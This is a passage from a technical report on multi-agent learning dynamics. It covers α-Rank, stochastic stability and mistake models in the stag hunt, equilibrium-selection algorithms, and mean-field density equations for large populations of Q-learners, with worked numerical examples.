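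Games with a whole loop of equilibria are also exceptional. For games with isolated equilibria, Milionis and colleagues give dynamics that converge by computing one equilibrium in advance and moving straight towards it, but computing an equilibrium is believed to take exponential time in general. They also have a version of their result for approximate equilibria, which covers a set of games of positive size but assumes that every approximate equilibrium is a rest point. None of this applies to random dynamics, and it does not apply directly to softmax learners with a fixed temperature, because their rest points are not the Nash equilibria.

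### Predicting a set instead of a point

Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2018), in *From Nash Equilibria to Chain Recurrent Sets*, conclude that we should predict the chain recurrent set of the learning dynamics rather than an equilibrium. They imagine someone computing a trajectory with rounding errors, while a demon chooses each error, up to some maximum size. A state is chain recurrent if the demon can always bring a trajectory that starts there back to it, however small the maximum. Every point of an internally chain transitive set is chain recurrent, so the chain recurrent set contains the limit sets that Benaïm's theorem guarantees for learners with shrinking steps.

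How informative the chain recurrent set is depends on the game. For replicator dynamics in potential games, Papadimitriou and Piliouras prove that it contains only the rest points. In zero-sum games that have an equilibrium with all actions in use, it is the entire state space. In matching pennies, for example, the loops around the centre lie arbitrarily close together, so a series of tiny errors can move the players from any loop to any other. The resulting prediction, that the players may end up anywhere, is correct but nearly uninformative. Adding exploration to matching pennies reduces the set of interior candidates to a single point, so for softmax learners the prediction is informative mainly because the temperature is positive.

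A second difficulty is computing the set. *α-Rank* (Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2019) replaces the continuous space with a finite graph whose nodes are the pure strategy profiles, in which no player randomises. Arrows show where a single player gains by switching, and the candidates for long-run behaviour are the groups of profiles that arrows lead into but not out of. The method is designed to rank AI agents by how well they do against each other, treating each agent as a strategy. The agents ranked include versions of the Go program AlphaGo and poker-playing programs.

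There may be several such groups, so α-Rank adds rare mutations to get a unique answer. Each player role becomes a population of m individuals who all use the same strategy. Now and then one individual switches at random, and the new strategy either takes over that population or dies out before the next mutation. If it earns Δ more than the old one, it takes over with probability

(1 − e^(−αΔ)) / (1 − e^(−mαΔ))

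Here α is the strength of selection, unrelated to the learning rate. For m = 50 and α = 0.1, the probability is 0.096 if the newcomer earns 1 more, 0.02 if it earns the same, and 0.0007 if it earns 1 less. These probabilities define a random walk over the profiles, and a profile's score is the fraction of time the walk spends there in the long run. In rock-paper-scissors, each strategy scores one third. Computing the scores takes time polynomial in the number of profiles, but that number grows exponentially with the number of players.

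α-Rank's scores describe one particular evolutionary process, and other learners may divide their time differently. Consider a version of matching pennies in which wins are worth 1 and losses 0, except that Alice earns 4 for matching on heads. Bob shows heads only 20% of the time in the Nash equilibrium, and he also averages 20% along the loops of the replicator equation. With strong selection, α-Rank depends only on whether a player gains from a switch, not on how much. Its walk therefore spends equal time at each of the four profiles, and Bob shows heads half the time.

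## A population playing the stag hunt with rare mistakes

α-Rank takes its rare mutations from a method that economists developed in the early 1990s for games with several stable outcomes. The stag hunt is a good game for learning the method, because it has only two such outcomes and we can compute the waiting times exactly.

Each of two players hunts either stag or hare. Catching a stag takes two hunters, so a player who hunts stag gets 4 if the partner does too and 0 otherwise. A player who hunts hare gets 3 whatever the partner does. The game has two strict Nash equilibria, one where both hunt stag and one where both hunt hare.

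In a large population where a share x hunts stag and partners meet at random, stag pays 4x on average and hare pays 3. Stag is therefore the better reply only if more than three quarters of the population hunts it. The replicator equation for this game is

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(4x − 3)

which is negative for x between 0 and 3/4 and positive between 3/4 and 1. If we spread starting points evenly from 0 to 1, 75% of them lead to all-hare and 25% to all-stag.

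All-stag is payoff dominant, meaning that everyone earns more there than at all-hare. All-hare is risk dominant, which in a symmetric game with two strategies means that hare is the better choice for a player who thinks the partner is equally likely to choose either. Hare then has an expected payoff of 3 and stag has 2. The risk-dominant equilibrium of such a game always has the larger basin under the replicator equation.

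### Counting mistakes

Suppose 20 agents play the stag hunt and sometimes make mistakes. In each round, every agent picks the better reply to the share of the population (itself included) that hunted stag in the last round. With probability 0.01, independently of the others, it then does the opposite. If exactly 15 agents hunted stag, the two strategies tie, and each agent repeats the choice it meant to make in the last round.

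Suppose everyone means to hunt stag. Five mistakes in the same round still leave 15 stag hunters, and everyone means to hunt stag again in the next round. Six mistakes leave 14, and the whole population switches to hare. The probability of at least six mistakes is

C(20,6) × 0.01⁶ × 0.99¹⁴ + … ≈ 3.4 × 10⁻⁸

where C(20,6) = 38,760 is the number of ways to choose the six agents, and the dots stand for the small probabilities of seven or more. All-stag therefore lasts about 30 million rounds on average. Leaving all-hare takes 16 simultaneous mistakes, which happen about once in 2 × 10²⁸ rounds. In the very long run, the population spends only about one part in 10²¹ of its time at all-stag, and this fraction goes to zero as mistakes become rarer. All-hare is the only stochastically stable state.

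The waits depend strongly on the number of agents and the error rate:

| Agents | Error rate | Average rounds to leave all-stag | Average rounds to leave all-hare |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 1% | 3 × 10⁷ | 2 × 10²⁸ |
| 20 | 10% | 90 | 3 × 10¹² |
| 100 | 1% | 3 × 10²⁸ | 2 × 10¹²⁹ |
| 100 | 10% | 2 × 10⁵ | 2 × 10⁵⁴ |

With 100 agents and 1% errors, leaving all-stag takes 26 simultaneous mistakes, so all-stag, the less stable convention, lasts about as long in the large group as the more stable convention does in the small one. If a round takes a millisecond, 30 million rounds take eight hours and 3 × 10²⁸ rounds take about 10¹⁸ years.

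The starting basin decides the outcome when the run is much shorter than the time it typically takes to leave all-stag, and noise decides it when the run is much longer. If 20 agents with a 1% error rate start at all-stag, they have a 99.7% chance of still being there after 100,000 rounds, but they almost certainly won't be there after a billion. For 100 agents with the same error rate, the starting basin decides the outcome in any run that anyone could carry out. Stochastic stability correctly describes this population's infinitely long run, but it's the wrong prediction for what an observer would see. At a 10% error rate, even 100 agents leave all-stag within a few hundred thousand rounds. Above 25%, all-stag is no longer a convention, because the average round has too few stag hunters to sustain it.

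### From two conventions to many

Dean Foster and H. Peyton Young introduced stochastically stable states into game theory in 1990. *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Mailath, Kandori and Rob, 1993) studies finite populations with continual mutations, much like the 20 hunters. *The Evolution of Conventions* (Young, 1993) studies players who respond to an incomplete record of past play, and proves a general theorem for finding the stochastically stable states. In coordination games with two players and two strategies, the risk-dominant convention is stochastically stable in both models.

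Young's method begins with the states, or cycles of states, that the process would never leave without mistakes. For each pair of these, we find the resistance, the smallest number of mistakes that takes the process from one to the other. More generally, a transition has resistance R if its probability shrinks in proportion to ε^R as the mistake rate ε goes to zero. With two conventions we only have to compare two resistances, here 6 and 16. With three or more, the route matters too. Consider three conventions with these resistances:

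| From | To A | To B | To C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **A** | – | 4 | 9 |
| **B** | 9 | – | 3 |
| **C** | 9 | 2 | – |

A is the hardest convention to leave, taking four mistakes compared with three for B and two for C, but it is also very hard to return to. To account for both, we draw trees for each convention, with one arrow out of every other convention, so that following the arrows always leads to the chosen one. A tree's total is the number of mistakes its arrows require. The lowest total for A is 2 + 9 = 11, from the tree that goes from C to B to A. For B it is 4 + 2 = 6, with arrows from A and C directly to B. For C it is 4 + 3 = 7, going from A to B to C. B has the lowest total of the three, so it is the stochastically stable state.

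The trees come from an exact formula for Markov chains, in which the long-run probability of a state is proportional to a sum over all trees that lead to it. Each tree contributes the product of the transition probabilities along its arrows. That product shrinks like ε raised to the tree's total resistance, so for very small ε only the trees with the least total resistance contribute noticeably to the sum.

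Computing the long-run distribution for a few small values of ε avoids the trees, but the results can appear to converge to the wrong limit, as Wicks and Greenwald (2012) warn in *An Algorithm for Computing Stochastically Stable Distributions with Applications to Multiagent Learning*. In the stag hunt with 100 agents and 1% errors, for example, the probability of leaving either convention is so small that ordinary floating-point arithmetic rounds the probability of staying to exactly 1. Both conventions then appear permanent, and the calculation cannot determine which one the long-run distribution favors. Their exact algorithm avoids this problem by repeatedly merging groups of states and tracking how each merger changes the distribution.

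### Waiting times and small steps

The trees show which convention is stochastically stable but not how long the process takes to reach it. In *Basins of Attraction, Long-Run Stochastic Stability, and the Speed of Step-by-Step Evolution*, Ellison (2000) introduced two numbers that help with both questions. The radius of a convention is the smallest number of mistakes that takes the process out of its basin. Its coradius is the number of mistakes needed to reach the basin from the worst possible starting state. If the radius is larger than the coradius, the convention is stochastically stable, and the expected wait to reach it grows no faster than 1/ε raised to the coradius. For the 20 hunters, all-hare has radius 16 and coradius 6.

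Passing this test is sufficient but not necessary for a convention to be the long-run outcome. In the example with three conventions, B has radius 3 and coradius 4, so the test is inconclusive even though B is the long-run outcome. Treating B and C as one group gives radius 9 and coradius 4, which at least rules out A.

Ellison also showed that change is much faster when it can happen in small steps. Suppose a transition takes six mistakes and ε = 0.01. If all six must happen together, the wait is of the order of 10¹² rounds. If the path has two stable stopping points, and it takes two mistakes to complete each leg and two to leave each stopping point, the wait is of the order of 10⁴ rounds. Ellison's modified coradius accounts for this by subtracting the radius of each stopping point from the total, giving 6 − 2 − 2 = 2.

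Who responds to whom can matter even more. Suppose the 20 hunters stand in a ring and each responds only to itself and its two neighbours. One mistaken hare hunter lowers the local share of stag hunters to two thirds for itself and both neighbours, so all three hunt hare in the next round. The group then grows by two each round, and after about ten rounds the whole ring hunts hare. Since the first mistake occurs after five or six rounds on average, all-stag lasts about 15 rounds instead of 30 million. Leaving all-hare takes 20 mistakes, because an agent hunts stag only if it and both neighbours just did, so any group of stag hunters smaller than the full ring shrinks. Large populations can therefore reach the stochastically stable state quickly, but only with a structure like this one, in which a few local mistakes can spread.

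### If mistakes are rarer in some states

So far every agent has made mistakes at the same rate in every state. In *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, Bergin and Lipman (1996) let the mistake rate differ between states and made few assumptions about the rest of the model, including how a mistake moves the population. They proved that suitably chosen small mistake rates can produce any long-run distribution that the process could have had without mistakes. In the stag hunt, this means all-stag, all-hare, or any division of time between them.

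In their example, 40% of starting points lead to the better-paid convention. They ask why players would experiment as much in that convention, where everyone already earns the highest payoff in the game, as in the worse one. If the mistake rate is ε in the worse convention's basin and ε^a in the better one's, then for a large population the better convention wins whenever a is above 3/2.

For our 20 hunters, the resistance to leaving all-stag rises from 6 to 6a, so all-stag is favored in the long run if a is above 16/6, or about 2.7. At a = 3, with a mistake rate of one in a hundred at all-hare and one in a million at all-stag, all-stag lasts about 3 × 10³¹ rounds, and the population spends 99.9% of the time there.

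This works only if the two rates go to zero at different speeds. If agents at all-stag always make a tenth as many mistakes as agents at all-hare, the resistances stay at 6 and 16, and all-hare is still selected as mistakes become rare. Bergin and Lipman acknowledge this and don't claim that any particular pattern of mistakes is right. They conclude that one needs a model of why mistakes happen before using them to make predictions.

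Plausible models differ on whether mistakes are rarer at all-stag or at all-hare. If satisfied agents experiment less, mistakes are rarer at all-stag. If mistakes that lose more are rarer, as under the softmax rule, they are rarer at all-hare, where a lone deviation loses 3 rather than 1. Suppose that one agent at a time revises its choice by softmax with a low temperature τ. A choice that loses d then has probability of about exp(−d/τ), so the probability of a sequence of mistakes depends on the sum of their losses. Leaving all-stag takes about N/4 mistakes in a population of N, with losses that fall from 1 to 0 and add up to N/8. Leaving all-hare takes about 3N/4 mistakes, with losses that fall from 3 to 0 and add up to 9N/8. The total loss is therefore nine times as large for leaving all-hare as for leaving all-stag. When all mistakes are equally likely, only their number matters, and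 the ratio is three.

For software agents, we can also measure the mistake rates directly. If the 20 hunters make mistakes 1% of the time at all-hare, their mistake rate at all-stag would have to be about 3 in a million for the two conventions to last equally long. A few thousand observed decisions in each convention would show whether a difference of that size is possible, and moderate measurement errors wouldn't change the answer. A rate that drifts over time is harder to handle. Bergin and Lipman cite Lawrence Blume's result that several long-run outcomes are possible if the mistake rate in a state falls quickly with the number of visits to it. Learning programs that explore less as they gain experience may well behave like this, and then an early accident can determine the convention permanently.

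The assumption that mistakes are independent should also be checked, particularly for agents that run the same software. If a shared fault made all 20 agents err together once in a million rounds, it would move them out of either convention equally often. They would then spend 49% of their time at all-stag, even though the ordinary mistake rate would still be 1% in both conventions.

### Noise first or population first

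The calculation for the 20 hunters is the first step of the noise-first order of limits, in which mistakes become rare and then the population grows. The population-first order reverses the two steps. In *Sample Path Large Deviations for Stochastic Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, Sandholm and Staudigl (2018) report Ken Binmore and Larry Samuelson's argument that taking the population limit suits most economic applications better.

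In the stag hunt, both orders of limits lead to all-hare. At an error rate of 1%, each additional agent multiplies the wait to leave all-stag by about 1.8 and the wait to leave all-hare by about 18, so the gap between the two waits widens as the population grows. If the payoff for hare is 2.1 instead of 3, hare is slightly risk dominant, and a large population ends up at all-hare. But a fixed population of five agents spends half its time in each convention, because leaving either one takes three mistakes.

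With three or more strategies, the order of the two limits also determines whether we can ignore the chance of drawing particular agents to revise. Suppose one randomly drawn agent revises its choice at a time, and a path between two conventions requires the last few users of some strategy to give it up. If three of the N agents still use it, the next draw picks one of them with probability 3/N. When N is fixed and noise goes to zero, this probability stays the same while mistakes become ever rarer, so we can ignore it. When N goes to infinity first, a long run of draws from a tiny group becomes exponentially unlikely, just as a long run of mistakes does, so we have to count both.

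Sandholm and Staudigl supplied the basic tool for the population-first order. For agents whose mistakes depend on payoffs, they derived how fast the probability of any set of unusual paths falls as the population grows. They used this result to describe long-run behaviour when the ODE has a single state that attracts all solutions, and gave an explicit solution for softmax choice in potential games. They left games with several stable states to later work.

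*Selection Problems in Large Deviations in Games Under the Logit Choice Protocol* (Tran, 2020) compared the two orders for coordination games with softmax agents. With two strategies, leaving a convention is equally hard in both orders, as earlier work had found. With more strategies, Tran proved this only for a process confined to states where every strategy keeps at least some fixed share of the population, however small. The conventions, where everyone uses the same strategy, lie just outside that region. So the order doesn't matter for softmax agents in the stag hunt. It probably doesn't matter in most larger coordination games either, but Tran's theorem doesn't settle the general case.

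### Learning rules that aim for the stag

If the type of mistake determines which convention survives, a designer can choose a learning rule whose mistakes favor the desired convention. *Equilibrium Selection for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zardini and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to stochastic games, in which the agents' actions also affect which situation they face next. One part of the algorithm estimates the long-run value of every combination of actions in every situation, and another part treats these values as the payoffs of an ordinary game and applies a known learning rule to them. Zhang and colleagues prove that, as noise goes to zero, the combined algorithm selects equilibria by the same criterion as the learning rule.

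In log-linear learning, a randomly drawn agent revises its action by softmax with temperature τ while the others keep theirs. In a potential game, the long-run probability of each joint action is proportional to exp(potential/τ). The potential of the two-player stag hunt is 3 if both hunt hare, 1 if both hunt stag and 0 otherwise, so at τ = 0.5 both players hunt hare 98% of the time and both hunt stag 2% of the time.

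Jason Marden and colleagues designed another rule, which gives each agent a mood. A content agent experiments with probability ε^c, where c is at least the number of agents, and otherwise repeats its action. A discontent agent acts at random. After a change, an agent that receives reward r, on a scale from 0 to 1, becomes content with probability ε^(1−r). At ε = 0.01, two agents who each receive 0.9 both become content with probability 0.40, but two who each receive 0.5 both do so with probability 0.01. The agents therefore tend to settle where the sum of their rewards is highest, even if that is not a Nash equilibrium.

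Zhang and colleagues tested both rules on a two-stage stag hunt. Two players who hunt stag in both stages get 3.75 each, while a hare is worth 2 in total, which they split if both hunt it. Over 100 runs of 10,000 updates each, log-linear learning concentrated on hare and the mood-based rule concentrated on stag, as predicted.

I don't expect this to work as well for larger groups. With 20 agents and ε = 0.01, a content agent would experiment with probability at most 10⁻⁴⁰, so selection would take too long to observe. The algorithm also needs every agent to observe the others' actions and store a value for each combination of them. Zhang and colleagues say that their guarantees concern the infinite long run and that the speed of convergence remains an open question. The guarantee for the mood-based rule also requires interdependent payoffs, meaning that no group of agents can be unaffected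 by what the rest do. The simple stag hunt fails this condition because a hare hunter gets 3 whatever the others do.

Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry*, try to change the basins instead of relying on noise. Their agents use policy gradients, so each adjusts its action probabilities in the direction that raises its own expected reward. A suitably stable equilibrium has a certified region of attraction around it, a ball in which the average update provably points inwards. Shcherbinin and colleagues ask how likely the agents are, after a given number of updates, to be inside such a region around an equilibrium that the designer prefers.

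To raise that probability, they add a correction for how an agent's behaviour affects what its partner learns. In the stag hunt, the partner gains 4x − 3 by choosing stag over hare if the agent hunts stag with probability x. Hunting stag more often therefore teaches the partner to do the same, which makes stag more rewarding for the agent. Ordinary policy gradients leave out this benefit.

On a grid of 441 starting points in a stag hunt, the correction enlarged the cooperative basin from 27.0% to 42.6%. It led to cooperation from 72 starting points that had failed under ordinary policy gradients, and no starting point that had succeeded now failed. Correcting only for how an agent's behaviour affects its own future learning had no effect. Larger updates without the correction did not help either, so update size alone does not explain the gain. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, cooperation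 succeeded in 8% of runs with ordinary policy gradients and in 37% with the full correction.

The theory guarantees less than the experiments show. Shcherbinin and colleagues prove that the certified region grows if the correction pulls towards the preferred equilibrium in a precise local sense, but they did not measure that pull. Instead, they checked that the first correction points roughly towards cooperation from the starting points on the grid. The basins in their experiments are the sets of starting points that ended in cooperation, which can be much larger than the certified balls.

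The method has not yet worked with neural networks. In a cooking game that requires two agents to cooperate, the partner correction alone gave a higher average return than the standard method (4.77 against 3.10), but the median was zero for both. One of the 25 runs with the correction reached 117, and without that run their average would have been about 0.1.

The correction also moves the rest point away from the Nash equilibrium, so Shcherbinin and colleagues switch it off after a warm-up. If the agents are in the certified region by then and stay there, they converge to the equilibrium. This guarantee assumes learning steps that shrink over time, so the noise dies out. If agents keep making mistakes, a better start doesn't make them any less likely to leave all-stag. With the 1% mistake rate from before, a better start would give 20 hunters about 30 million rounds of stag, and 100 hunters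 more rounds than they would ever play.

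## Large populations of Q-learners

In the stag hunt with rare mistakes, the agents remembered only the last round, so the share hunting stag was enough to describe the whole population. Q-learners estimate each action's value from their own past rewards, so two agents who take the same action in a round may have very different estimates. A thousand agents with two actions have 2,000 estimates, so the ODE system has 2,000 coupled equations. If the agents meet at random, a single equation for the distribution of estimates can replace those 2,000.

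### From a thousand agents to one density

Hu, Leung and Leung derived such an equation for softmax learners in *Modelling the Dynamics of Multiagent Q-Learning in Repeated Symmetric Games* (2019). In each round, every agent picks one action, plays it against m randomly drawn opponents, and moves its estimate for that action towards the average payoff, without discounting.

An agent's expected payoff is linear in its opponent's choice probabilities, so its expected payoff against a randomly drawn opponent is the same as against one fictitious player who uses the population's average probabilities, x̄. Since every agent faces the same fictitious player, two agents with the same estimates have the same expected update, and we only need to know how many agents hold each set of estimates.

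With actions A and B, each agent is a point in a plane with coordinates q(A) and q(B). Let p(q, t) be the density of agents at point q at time t, with one unit of time standing for 1/α rounds as before. An agent at q moves with velocity

v(a) = P(a) [ r(a, x̄) − q(a) ]

in the direction of each action a, where r(a, x̄) is the expected payoff against the fictitious player. This is the Q-learning ODE from the first section with γ = 0.

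Now consider a small box in this plane, of width w and height h. The agents that cross its left edge during a short time dt are those within v(A)·dt of the edge, which makes n·p·v(A)·h·dt agents. The same count applies to the other three edges. No agent appears or disappears, so the number in the box changes only by what crosses the edges:

change in n·p·w·h = n·h·dt·[ p·v(A) at left − p·v(A) at right ] + n·w·dt·[ p·v(B) at bottom − p·v(B) at top ]

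Dividing by n·w·h·dt and shrinking the box gives the continuity equation:

∂p/∂t = − Σ ∂/∂q(a) [ p · v(a) ], with x̄(a) = ∫ P(a) p(q, t) dq

The density at a point rises if more agents flow in than out, and the flow follows the expected Q-update. The same equation describes the density of a fluid. Here the density also affects the velocities, because it determines the average play x̄, which sets the payoffs.

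### Where independence comes in

The derivation assumes that Alice's estimates are independent of her opponents' estimates. It also replaces the actual average play of n agents with its expected value, which requires their random choices to be nearly independent.

Without the first assumption, independence, the equation does not close. *Selfish optimization and collective learning in populations* (2021) shows this for learners that follow the gradient of their own payoff. The distribution for one agent in the next round depends on the current distribution for pairs, which depends on the distribution for groups of four. If agents are independent, the density for a pair is the product of two single-agent densities, so the equation involves only the single-agent density.

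In a finite population, the agents' estimates are never exactly independent. After Alice and Bob play each other, both of their estimates reflect the same encounter. But among 1,000 agents with one random opponent per round, they meet again only after about 1,000 rounds on average. If the learning rate α is 0.1 and Alice repeats the action she played against Bob every other round, the weight of that encounter in her estimate shrinks by a factor of about 10²³ over 1,000 rounds.

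The velocity also leaves out the noise around each agent's expected update, which is a separate approximation and turned out to be the weaker of the two.

### Tests by simulation

Hu, Leung and Leung compared the equation with simulations of 1,000 agents in four games: a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which players gain by choosing the same side, a stag hunt, and hawk–dove, in which the best response to a yielding opponent is aggression. The learning rate was 0.1 and the temperature 0.5. (These papers use τ for the inverse temperature; the values here follow this report's convention.) Each agent met either 50 opponents per round or all 999. The predicted and simulated average estimates generally overlapped in all four games. In the stag hunt, the equation also tracked the population from three other starting distributions, which led to different patterns of play.

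The comparison is between curves, with no measure of error. Each simulated curve is an average over 100 runs, which removes most of the fluctuations that a single population of 1,000 would show. Near a boundary between two basins of attraction, averaging could even produce a curve that no single run resembles.

Hu, Leung and colleagues extended the equation in *The Evolutionary Dynamics of Independent Learning Agents in Population Games* (2020) to any rule in which an agent's expected change depends only on its own state, its reward and information that all agents share. They tested it on Q-learning, Cross learning and gradient ascent, again with 1,000 agents and 100 runs. One game was the El Farol bar problem, where going out is the better choice only if less than 60% of the population goes. The equation tracked average attendance even when the threshold dropped to 20% midway and later rose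 to 50%.

Two of their results for Q-learners follow from the temperature. In a public goods game where the payoff for defecting is always 0.5 higher, defection levelled off at around 70% instead of 100%, close to the 73% that the logit formula gives at a temperature of 0.5. In a choice between Mac and Windows, Mac has the higher payoff once a third of the population uses it. From a start of about 28% Mac users, the other two kinds of learners all ended up with Windows, while the Q-learners switched to Mac. Hu and colleagues conclude that Q-learners are less sensitive to initial conditions. A narrower explanation is that at this temperature the game has only one logit equilibrium, with 98% on Mac. An equilibrium with most agents on Windows appears only below a temperature of about 0.32, so Q-learners that explore less should also be sensitive to their starting point.

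Leung, Hu and Leung, in *Modelling the Dynamics of Multi-Agent Q-learning*, simulated 2,000 agents and found that the 2019 equation deviated significantly from the average estimates when each agent had one or two opponents per round, especially in the stag hunt and hawk–dove games. They added a diffusion term, which spreads out the density as random payoffs make the agents' estimates diverge, and the new equation matched the simulations much better.

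An update is noisy because the agent chooses its action at random and because its opponents are chosen at random. The noise from the agent's own choice vanishes as the estimate approaches the expected reward, but the noise from the choice of opponents persists, with a variance proportional to 1/m. In the stag hunt, if half the population hunts stag, a stag hunter with one opponent receives 0 or 3. At α = 0.1, its estimate keeps fluctuating with a standard deviation of about 0.34. With 50 opponents, the standard deviation falls to 0.05, which explains why the earlier tests went well.

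This noise can also lower the average estimate. An agent that has been unlucky with an action plays it less, so its low estimate lasts longer than a lucky agent's high one. The average estimate then settles below the true expected reward, whereas in the 2019 equation the two are equal at any rest point.

The number of opponents also changed the outcome of the stag hunt. With many opponents, the population stayed at half stag and half hare, and with few, it settled on more stag. But this game was unusually sensitive. Stag beats hare by 2x − 1 on average, as in the matching game of the second section, and the temperature was exactly the critical 0.5. At that temperature, a bias of only 0.025 in favour of stag moves a population of identical agents from 50% to 70% stag. The failure is real, but it would probably be smaller in a stag hunt at another temperature.

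### When the average agent misleads

A further simplification is to write one equation for an average agent. *Catastrophe by Design in Population Games* (2020), for example, uses a single variable for both an agent's choice probabilities and the state of the population. This is consistent if all agents start with the same estimates, because in the limit identical agents remain identical.

If agents start with different estimates, a model that tracks only the average agent can predict the wrong convention. In the stag hunt from the previous section, stag pays 4x and hare pays 3. Suppose the temperature is 0.1 and every agent estimates hare's payoff at 3, but 60% estimate stag's at 3.6 and 40% at 2.6.

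| | Estimate for stag | Probability of stag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Optimists (60%) | 3.6 | 0.998 |
| Pessimists (40%) | 2.6 | 0.018 |
| Actual population | 3.2 on average | 0.61 on average |
| "Average agent" | 3.2 | 0.88 |

If every agent held the population's average estimates, 88% would start by hunting stag. The payoff for stag would be 3.52, the agents' estimates of it would rise, and everyone would settle on stag. In the actual population, 61% start by hunting stag, so its payoff is 2.42. The optimists' estimates fall, which reduces the payoff further, and after one unit of time (ten rounds at α = 0.1) only about 7% still hunt stag. The outcomes differ because softmax is nonlinear, so the average of the agents' probabilities is not the probability at their average estimate.

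Tracking the distribution of choice probabilities instead of estimates would not solve the problem, because two agents with the same probabilities can have different ones after the same action and reward. Suppose one agent has estimates of 0 for both actions and another has estimates of 3 for both, so each agent plays either action with probability 0.5. Both play A and receive 1. At α = 0.1, the first agent's estimate for A rises to 0.1 and the second's falls to 2.8. At a temperature of 0.5, the first agent then plays A with probability 0.55 in the next round and the second with probability 0.40.

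*The Dynamics of Q-learning in Population Games* (Hu, Leung and colleagues, 2022) gives a case where a simpler equation predicted the wrong outcome. Agents chose between two products. The first gave the higher payoff only if enough agents chose it, and that threshold rose from 20% to 50% of the population early in the run. The replicator equation with exploration, applied to the population shares, predicted that agents would quickly move to the first product. In all 100 simulations of 1,000 agents, everyone converged on the second, as the continuity equation predicted. This comparison does not isolate the effect of different starting estimates, because the replicator equation also assumes that agents update every action in every round. The same paper shows, using a public goods game in which all agents start out identical, that this assumption alone makes the predicted change too fast.

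Differences between agents need not last. At a rest point of the continuity equation, all agents have the same estimates, which equal the expected payoffs. *Regret Minimization in Population Network Games* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proves that differences vanish under a related rule, smooth regret matching, where agents track how much better each action would have done. Every agent's estimate of the advantage of one action over another moves towards the same target at the same rate, so the gap between any two agents shrinks in proportion to 1/t. Q-learners revise their estimates at unequal rates, so an agent who is pessimistic about hunting stag and almost never does it may stay pessimistic for a very long time. Even with regret matching, the simulations suggest that initial differences can affect which equilibrium the population reaches.

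### Fixed networks

On a fixed network, Alice plays the same neighbours, including Bob, in every round. Bob's current estimates depend on Alice's earlier actions, which depended on Bob's actions before that, so their histories become correlated. Adding agents elsewhere in the network does not weaken this correlation.

The average share of stag hunters can then be a poor guide to the payoffs individual agents receive. Suppose half the agents on a large ring hunt stag. If they are scattered at random, on average half of a stag hunter's neighbours also hunt stag, and it earns an average of 2 with the payoffs above. If they form one continuous block, nearly every stag hunter has two stag-hunting neighbours and earns 4. Stag therefore looks worse than hare in the first case and better in the second, even though the population average is the same.

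*A Formal Model for Multiagent Q-Learning Dynamics on Regular Graphs* (2022) keeps the independence assumption but accounts for the small number of neighbours. On a regular graph, every agent has the same number of neighbours, k. The model treats the neighbours' actions as k independent draws from the population's average play, and averages the flow of agents over all possible combinations of those actions. Its predictions closely matched simulations of 100 agents playing a prisoner's dilemma, hawk–dove and a common interest game on lattices and random regular graphs. Most of these agents started with estimates of zero and explored a lot, which gives blocks little chance to form. A coordination game at a low temperature, with mixed starting estimates, would be a harder test.

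Geng, Barfuss and Chen, in *Emergent Fast-Slow Dynamics in Multi-Agent Q-Learning for Networked Stochastic Games*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, go one step further with a pair approximation. They track the joint density of estimates for two connected agents, so Alice's and Bob's estimates can be correlated. To predict how Bob will change, one also needs to know about his other neighbour Carol, given both Alice and Bob. The approximation drops Alice:

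Prob(Carol's estimates | Alice's and Bob's) ≈ Prob(Carol's estimates | Bob's)

This approximation keeps the direct correlation between neighbours and discards any further link between Alice and Carol. It should work best on networks with few short loops. On a square lattice, Alice and Carol may share a second neighbour, which the approximation ignores.

Their model also gives each connection its own changing environment. In the main test, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 0.5 and raises the partner's by 5 in a prosperous state but only 1.2 in a degraded one. Mutual cooperation leads to the prosperous state with probability 0.8, and any defection lowers this to 0.3. The speed at which the environment changes does not depend on α, while the average speed of learning is proportional to α and the effect of noise on the density is proportional to α². For small α, one can therefore treat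 the environment as already settled and the learning as deterministic.

With 100 agents on a regular lattice, a learning rate α of 0.001 and a discount factor of 0.8, the theory predicted that all agents would learn to cooperate in both states. Simulations averaged over 10 runs closely followed the predicted curves. Cooperation did not emerge when the benefit was 1.2 in both states. The predictions were also accurate on random regular graphs of different degrees, where learning was faster with more neighbours. The simplification for small α worked well when α was below about 0.001.

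The main text shows the agreement as matching curves and gives no numerical errors. It also does not compare the pair approximation with the simpler model that treats neighbours as independent, so it is hard to tell how much of the accuracy comes from tracking pairs. All the networks were regular, and a network with a few highly connected agents would need separate densities for agents with different numbers of neighbours.

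Hussain, Leonte and colleagues (2023), in *Stability of Multi-Agent Learning*, derive a sufficient condition for Q-learning dynamics on a network to converge to a unique equilibrium. The condition depends on the pairwise games and the structure of the network but not explicitly on the number of agents, so a large network is not necessarily unstable.

### How many agents, and for how long

The random error in the average play of n independent agents shrinks like 1/√n. If each agent chooses between actions A and B with equal probability, the share playing A in one round typically differs from 50% by 16 percentage points with 10 agents, 5 with 100 and 1.6 with 1,000. These figures fit the advice of Hu and colleagues (2022) that the continuity equation works well for at least hundreds of agents but may be inaccurate for dozens.

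They do not derive a rate of convergence, but the general theory of interacting particles supplies one. For smooth dynamics and a fixed time span T, the typical error is at most C(T)/√n, a result usually credited to Alain-Sol Sznitman's 1991 lecture notes. The constant C(T) does not depend on n but can grow exponentially with T. The bound compares the population with a mean-field equation that includes each agent's noise. The continuity equation omits that noise, so it also requires α to be small. With two million agents instead of 2,000, the population with one opponent each would have deviated just as much from the 2019 equation.

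The exponential growth matters when a population starts near a boundary between basins. In the matching game at a temperature of 0.25, a small lean towards A or B grows at a rate of 0.5 per unit of time. With 1,000 agents, the initial imbalance is typically 1.6 percentage points and reaches 25 points after about 5.5 units, or 55 rounds at α = 0.1. With a million agents, it is typically 0.05 points and takes about 124 rounds to reach 25. The prediction of even mixing therefore stays usable for only a little over twice as long with a thousand times as many agents.

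Near a stable convention, such errors do not build up, and the mean-field prediction can stay accurate for a time that typically grows exponentially with the number of agents, as it did for the stag hunters.

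## Q-learners without memory in the prisoner's dilemma

In simulations of the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, pairs of Q-learners with epsilon-greedy exploration often spend most of their time cooperating. Defecting earns 2 − g more than cooperating whatever the other agent does, so an agent with correct estimates of both payoffs would defect. These Q-learners also cannot punish a partner for defecting, because they store only one number per action and keep no record of the last round. The next section covers agents that remember the last round.

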